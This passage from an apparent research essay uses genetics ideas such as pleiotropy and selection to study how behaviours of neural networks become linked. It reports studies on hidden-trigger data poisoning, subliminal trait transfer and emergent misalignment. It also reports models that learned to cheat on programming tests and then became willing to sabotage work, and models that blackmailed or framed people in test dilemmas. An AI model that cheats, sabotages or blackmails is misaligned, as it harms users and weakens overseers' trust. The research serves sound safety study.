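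A smaller network shows how this can happen in the weights. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress a list of which of 10,000 words occur in a passage, and then to reconstruct it. Each word i has a direction w(i) in the compressed list, and f(i) is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise. Before a final step that sets negative values to zero, the reconstruction of word i is

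|w(i)|² f(i) + Σ (w(i)·w(j)) f(j) + b(i),

where the sum covers all other words j and b(i) is a constant. If "December" and "Christmas" have overlapping directions, the presence of one strengthens the reconstruction of the other. This helps when the words often occur together and does harm when they do not. With only 200 numbers for the 10,000 words, related words formed clear clusters. With 800 numbers the clusters weakened, but they returned when the researchers penalised large weights.

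*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) argues that co-occurrence can also favor separate directions, because overlapping directions can cancel and lose information when two features are often active together. The two accounts are compatible, because overlap saves space when one feature helps to predict another, but is unnecessary when a network has enough space.

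Evidence from larger models is mixed. In *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, Nordfors (2026) studied "archetypes", patterns of relations that recur in many fields, such as the tipping point. He identified sets of neurons for archetypes and for topics in Qwen3.8-27B, and silenced one set at a time. Without the tipping-point neurons, the model no longer recognised the pattern in a text about a collapsing ecosystem, but still identified the topic as ecology. When he silenced the ecology neurons instead, it still described a critical threshold but identified the topic as biophysics.

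These sets overlap. One neuron responds mainly to the tipping point and slightly to ecology, thermodynamics and collective behaviour, topics in which tipping points are common. Nordfors proposes that such sharing helps the model predict an archetype's usual topics, but calls this "an explanation, not yet a result". A single neuron cannot show that co-occurrence causes sharing. Each set contains about 4 per cent of the model's neurons, so even two sets chosen at random would share about 4 per cent of their neurons. A stronger test would check whether archetypes and topics that co-occur more often in the training text share more neurons.

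*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compared 14,196 pairs of programming constructs and found no such pattern. Constructs of the same type, such as different warnings, tended to share neurons, but constructs did not group with the parts they must contain, even though the two always co-occur. Frequent co-occurrence is therefore not always enough to produce shared neurons.

### Why later fine-tuning is a different test

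Training on data in which two behaviours co-occur can create a shared mechanism, so the researcher has to return to a version of the network from before it saw that data. Retraining that version on data in which the behaviours occur independently tests whether they would have become connected without the co-occurrence. Fine-tuning the finished network on the same independent data tests whether further training can undo a connection that has already formed.

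The picture classifiers that Lubana and colleagues trained without boxes from the start ignored boxes. But those trained first with boxes in 60 per cent of pictures, and then on 2,500 pictures without boxes, still relied on them. With medium-sized training steps, their accuracy was 76 per cent on pictures without boxes but only 24 per cent when a box was in a random position. When the researchers replaced the picture but kept the box, these classifiers gave the answer that the box indicated 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent by chance.

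The later pictures contained no boxes, so training did not penalise the networks for using them. Training on pictures with boxes in random positions would have penalised this, and such pictures would be closer to the independent data in the four-part design. Lubana and colleagues also developed a method that pushes the weights away from the original solution and makes the network treat pictures with and without boxes alike. It reduced the 83 per cent to 9 per cent while keeping accuracy on pictures without boxes at 74 per cent.

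Earlier training can affect how a model responds to later training, even when it leaves no visible difference in behaviour. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared language models that had seen different data late in their initial training. After fine-tuning, the models were similarly capable and similarly good at following instructions and refusing requests, but they diverged when given the same further training.

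In genetics, a correlation between traits that survives many generations of random mating is evidence of pleiotropy. In a neural network, a correlation that survives later fine-tuning is weaker evidence that the network had a shared component before training, because the original training data may have created that component.

### Hidden effects of the training examples

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, complicates any attempt to make traits independent by changing the data. A teacher network with a trait, such as a preference for owls, generates data that seems unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers. A student network trained on these lists can acquire the preference even though they never mention owls. If the two networks start with the same weights, imitating the teacher's numbers can move the student's weights in the same direction as the teacher's.

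A common origin makes this much more likely but is not essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested animal preferences in small language models. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 per cent of students showed a stronger preference than every control, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, the figures fell to 19 per cent and 0.8 points.

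In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect usually weakened or disappeared when the test instructions differed from those in training. It also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small added set, although Tang and colleagues observed it under full training in another model.

The student may acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that prefers emerald can increase a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that some other trait gained more than the teacher's in 678 of 900 cases.

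This matters for the four-part design because researchers often use language models to write training examples. If a model that both flatters and lies writes the "flattering only" examples, training on them may also pass on the tendency to lie, even if every statement in them is true. Using an unrelated network to write all four kinds of example would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data, meant to give a network a hidden behaviour. In one experiment, poisoned examples were meant to make a model answer in German when a certain name appeared in the prompt. They had no effect on their own. When the researchers added clean examples of the same task without the name, the model answered up to 72 per cent of prompts with the name in German, and none of those without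 it. Replacing all the clean examples with unrelated ones eliminated the effect. Adding clean examples also strengthened a hidden behaviour in an image classifier, from 10 to 61 per cent.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on co-occurrence. In the poisoned data, the task and the name always appear together, so the model can learn to link the behaviour to either one. Training tends to link it to the task, which does not occur in ordinary conversation, so the behaviour stays hidden. The clean examples show the task without the behaviour, which makes the name the better predictor.

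Adding examples to a dataset can change what a network learns from the examples already there, whereas adding animals that lack an allele to a population does not change the allele's effect in the animals that have it. If a researcher tries to separate flattery from falsehood by adding flattering but true answers from a new source, the network may learn to make false claims only when a prompt resembles the old source. A test with ordinary prompts would then miss those claims. All four kinds of example (flattering or not, true or false) should therefore come from the same sources in the same format, and the tests should include prompts that resemble the original data.

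## Random changes and selective training in networks

Mutation accumulation and artificial selection both have workable counterparts in neural networks. For mutation accumulation, a researcher can randomly change many copies of a network and see whether two behaviours change together. For artificial selection, a researcher can train one network for one behaviour and measure the other. Researchers can run either experiment without a list of the network's components.

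### Random changes in place of mutations

To imitate mutation, a researcher adds a small random number to every weight:

θ′ = θ + σε.

Here θ is the list of weights, ε is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the change. The researcher makes a few hundred copies of the network, each with its own ε, and scores them all on the same prompts. The correlation between two behaviours across the copies corresponds to the mutational correlation. It describes the current network, so a component that both behaviours use counts as shared even if it formed because they co-occurred in the training data.

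For very small changes, the researcher can calculate the correlation between the effects on two behaviours without making the copies. A behaviour's gradient lists how fast the behaviour changes as each weight changes. If g(X) and g(Y) are the gradients of behaviours X and Y, the random change alters X by about σg(X)·ε and Y by about σg(Y)·ε. Across many draws of ε, the correlation between these two effects equals the cosine of the angle between the gradients. This calculation requires a measure of each behaviour that varies smoothly with the weights, such as the probability of a flattering answer rather than a count of flattering answers.

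Two behaviours can depend on the same weights even when their cosine is zero. Weights that affect both behaviours in the same direction can cancel out weights that affect them in opposite directions, just as pleiotropic effects can cancel in a genetic correlation.

### False correlations from general damage

Larger random changes also damage the network, and the damage can affect both behaviours. A copy that writes gibberish neither flatters nor makes false claims. Suppose that the damage grows with σ², and that the total changes in X and Y are σu − kσ² and σv − mσ². Here u and v are the effects of the random direction, and k and m are the network's sensitivity to damage. Because ε and −ε are equally likely, u and v average zero. If σ varies from copy to copy, independently of the direction, then

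Cov(X,Y) = E[σ²]Cov(u,v) + km Var(σ²).

The second term corresponds to unequal numbers of mutations among mutation-accumulation lines. Suppose u and v are independent, each with a variance of 1, and k and m are both 0.5. If σ is 1 in half the copies and 3 in the other half, the covariance is 4 and each variance is 9, so the behaviours correlate at 0.44 without any shared effect. If σ is the same in every copy, the correlation is zero.

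A researcher can give every copy of a network the same σ, whereas geneticists can't give every line the same number of mutations. In a network with 7 billion weights, the length of ε then varies by less than 0.001 per cent. Changes of the same size can still damage some copies more than others if the network is very sensitive to a few directions. If the researcher makes the copies by fine-tuning on unrelated data, some datasets will change the weights more than others, so the researcher should compare copies with similar amounts of change and similar general ability.

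### Five hundred altered copies

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, ran an experiment of this kind, though on abilities and not on behaviours such as flattery. They applied 500 random changes to Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, all with a σ of 0.005. They scored each copy on seven tasks: four in mathematics and one each in programming, story writing and chemistry. After converting the scores to ranks, they calculated

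discordance = 1 − average correlation between tasks.

Discordance rose with model size. Gan and Isola conclude that the altered copies of large models are specialists, and that the changes that most improve one task tend to harm others.

A discordance of 1, however, means only that scores on the tasks are uncorrelated on average. A copy chosen for its high score on one task would then score about as well on the others as the average altered copy, which may well be worse than the original. This could happen even if no change improved one task at another's expense. Differences in damage may also explain part of the trend with size. Random changes mostly made the small models worse, and if they damaged some copies more than others, those copies' scores would have fallen together on every task.

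Noise in the scores also raises discordance. Suppose two copies are equally good, but on 40 of 200 questions only one of them is right. Chance alone will typically make their scores differ by about 3 percentage points. If half the variance in each task's scores is noise of this kind, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.3. A researcher could estimate the noise by splitting each task's questions into halves and checking how well the copies' scores on one half predict their scores on the other.

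Gan and Isola also selected the best 50 of up to 5,000 altered copies and let them vote on each answer, which mostly matched or beat standard training methods. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains but got similar ones without changing any weights. They added a fixed random number to the model's score for each possible next word, which only made each copy more likely to choose some words and less likely to choose others. With the same selection and voting, this raised one model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, compared with 74.7 per cent for random weight changes. The two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

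The gains from voting are therefore weak evidence that random changes alter components specific to a task. On the chemistry test, the altered word preferences produced a higher score than the altered weights, but only by naming the most common type of reaction more often. A preference for certain words could also make behaviours correlate. For example, a copy that favours words of agreement may both flatter more and endorse more false claims.

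### Universal pleiotropy in networks

Kacser and Burns's version of universal pleiotropy cannot be tested in organisms. In a network, a researcher can detect even tiny effects by reading the exact probability of every possible next word before and after a change. Nearly every update changes nearly every probability, because the same weights produce all the outputs. A small update leaves an output unchanged only if it is at right angles to that output's gradient, which almost never happens by chance.

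An update to a network's weights usually affects all of the network's behaviours, so the size of the effects is more informative than the number of behaviours affected. For example, an update that raises the probability of a flattering answer from 10 to 60 per cent, and that of a false one from 10 to 10.01 per cent, affects both behaviours but hardly connects them. Some updates affect fewer behaviours, because some weights matter only when a particular word is in the prompt, and some networks send each piece of text through only a few of their blocks of weights. Rounding can also remove the smallest effects.

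Fine-tuning is especially likely to have wide effects. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, fine-tuned 18 language models on 17 tasks and 9 behaviours and compared the activations before and after. On the tasks, fine-tuning moved the activations for different questions in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.91 to the mean change. When they replaced each question's change with the average change, the models kept 85 per cent of the improvement.

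They then trained only one list of numbers per layer, which the model adds to its activations on every prompt. Average accuracy on the tasks rose from 62.0 to 74.6 per cent, compared with 74.5 per cent for LoRA. The addition changes the activations even on unrelated prompts, though later layers may turn it into a large effect on one answer and a negligible effect on another. Gröger and colleagues computed their averages within one task at a time, so the cosine of 0.91 does not show that unrelated behaviours change together.

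### Rewarding one behaviour and measuring another

In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This resembles artificial selection, with responses in place of animals. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the effect on an unrewarded trait with the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

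ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs].

T is the average level of the trait, s is a response's trait score, and ω is the response's new probability divided by its old one. The first term is positive if training tends to make responses with high trait scores more probable. The second term covers changes in the score of a given response, and is zero for traits that depend only on the response's text.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with prompts that included another person's suggested answer. They rewarded only correct answers but varied how often the suggestion was correct. Afterwards they tested whether wrong suggestions changed the model's answers.

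Suppose a model guesses among four options, so it agrees with the suggestion 25 per cent of the time. One update then multiplies the probability of each correct response by 1.3 and of each wrong one by 0.9. The middle column gives the calculated share of responses that agree with the suggestion after this update, and the last column gives the experimental result after 100 updates.

| Suggestions correct in training | Calculated agreement after one update | Observed effect of wrong suggestions |
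|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.5% | Close to zero |
| 25% | 25.0% | Close to zero |
| 50% | 27.5% | Model follows almost all of them |
| 75% | 30.0% | Model follows almost all of them |
| 90% | 31.5% | Model follows almost all of them |

The correlated response thus depended on an association that the researchers controlled, much as a response due to linkage disequilibrium depends on which alleles occur together. The comparison with hitchhiking is loose, however, because a hitchhiking allele need not be beneficial itself, whereas following suggestions that were usually correct earned the model more reward.

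The predicted and observed changes in this trait differed by less than 0.033. This agreement is a check on the measurements, not evidence about the cause, because the Price equation is true by definition, whatever mechanism connects the trait to the reward.

Forecasting a whole training run requires further assumptions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates how much a behaviour changes per batch of training by multiplying a constant by the behaviour's prevalence and its average advantage in reward. The equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, using a constant fitted to one run and measurements made before reinforcement learning began. Like the breeder's equation for a correlated response, it can predict well without identifying the cause.

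### Holding the second behaviour back

A researcher can also train for one behaviour while discouraging the other, much as Conner and colleagues selected for longer filaments and shorter tubes in wild radish. The best-studied case in networks is emergent misalignment. Training on bad answers can cause it, but Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, found that training a model to stop refusing requests in one narrow domain can also cause misalignment elsewhere.

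Turner, Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that a model could learn to give bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned, if training also penalised changes in its answers on other subjects. But the general solution, in which the model does become broadly misaligned, fitted the training examples better for a given size of weight change, and random changes to the weights harmed it less. Both differences could help to explain why ordinary training finds the general solution.

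Changing the learning rate schedule does not seem to be enough to avoid emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 schedules on one model and one dataset, and none improved general alignment without fitting the training examples less well. The results of Gröger and colleagues suggest a possible reason. Adding a constant vector to the activations can change a model's answers on every subject, but to confine the change to medicine, the model must also learn when to apply it.

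Inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples and removes it afterwards, discourages the second behaviour without penalising it. Tan and colleagues tried it on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, answers that cheat on a task, and unpopular tastes in art and music. In all three, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced general misalignment. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the instruction. For insecure code, a similar-looking instruction that did not mention any fault in the code had no such effect on misalignment.

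The method also works in reinforcement learning. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks that rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat and also became more willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared. The spread from cheating to sabotage therefore depended on how the prompts presented cheating.

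### The same improvement with different side effects

Training for good behaviour can also have wide or narrow effects. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained copies on different examples and repeated the test. In the table, a token is a short piece of text.

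| Training examples | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind of examples, but more of them | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows show almost the same improvement on the test, but the model trained on advice performed best overall in a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misalignment in audits of other situations. The examples differed in more than subject, because Claude Sonnet 4 had also rewritten its first drafts of the advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate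 of misaligned actions was 19 per cent.

Two breeders who select equally strongly on the same trait in the same population should get the same correlated response on average. But two sets of training examples can improve one of a network's behaviours equally and affect another very differently. A researcher should therefore repeat the experiment with several kinds of examples before concluding that two behaviours are connected or separate.

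The effects of fine-tuning also depend on earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned them identically, and the models generalised to different values. Similarly, Houle and Fierst found that new mutations produced different patterns of covariance in two inbred genotypes of fruit fly.

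Reports differ on how often alignment training has wide effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations and in larger models. But Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts could be true, because Chen and colleagues report the best methods from a search, and less successful methods may have had narrower effects.

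### Why separation does not rule out a shared mechanism

In Conner and colleagues' radishes, filaments and tubes diverged while their genetic correlation stayed above 0.8. Two behaviours of a network can also diverge while a component that affects both stays fully active. Suppose this component raises flattery and falsehood by 1 unit each, and training adds a second component that lowers falsehood by 1 unit. The network will then flatter more without making more false claims.

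Training may also make the second behaviour depend on the prompt. Tan and colleagues' insecure-code models became misaligned again when given prompts such as "You write insecure code", although this instruction had not appeared in training and does not ask for misalignment in general. The models had therefore kept some connection between insecure code and wider misalignment that ordinary prompts did not activate.

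Two behaviours may have different mechanisms even if training fails to separate them. The penalty may have been too weak, or the training examples may not have shown one behaviour without the other.

A better test is to measure the correlation again after the separation, as Conner and colleagues did. The researcher could apply the same random changes to the network before and after the selective training, or compare the angle between the two gradients at both points. If the behaviours still respond together to small changes, they probably still share a mechanism, and later training on one could bring back the other. If they now respond independently, the selective training has probably weakened the connection between them, at least for the prompts tested.
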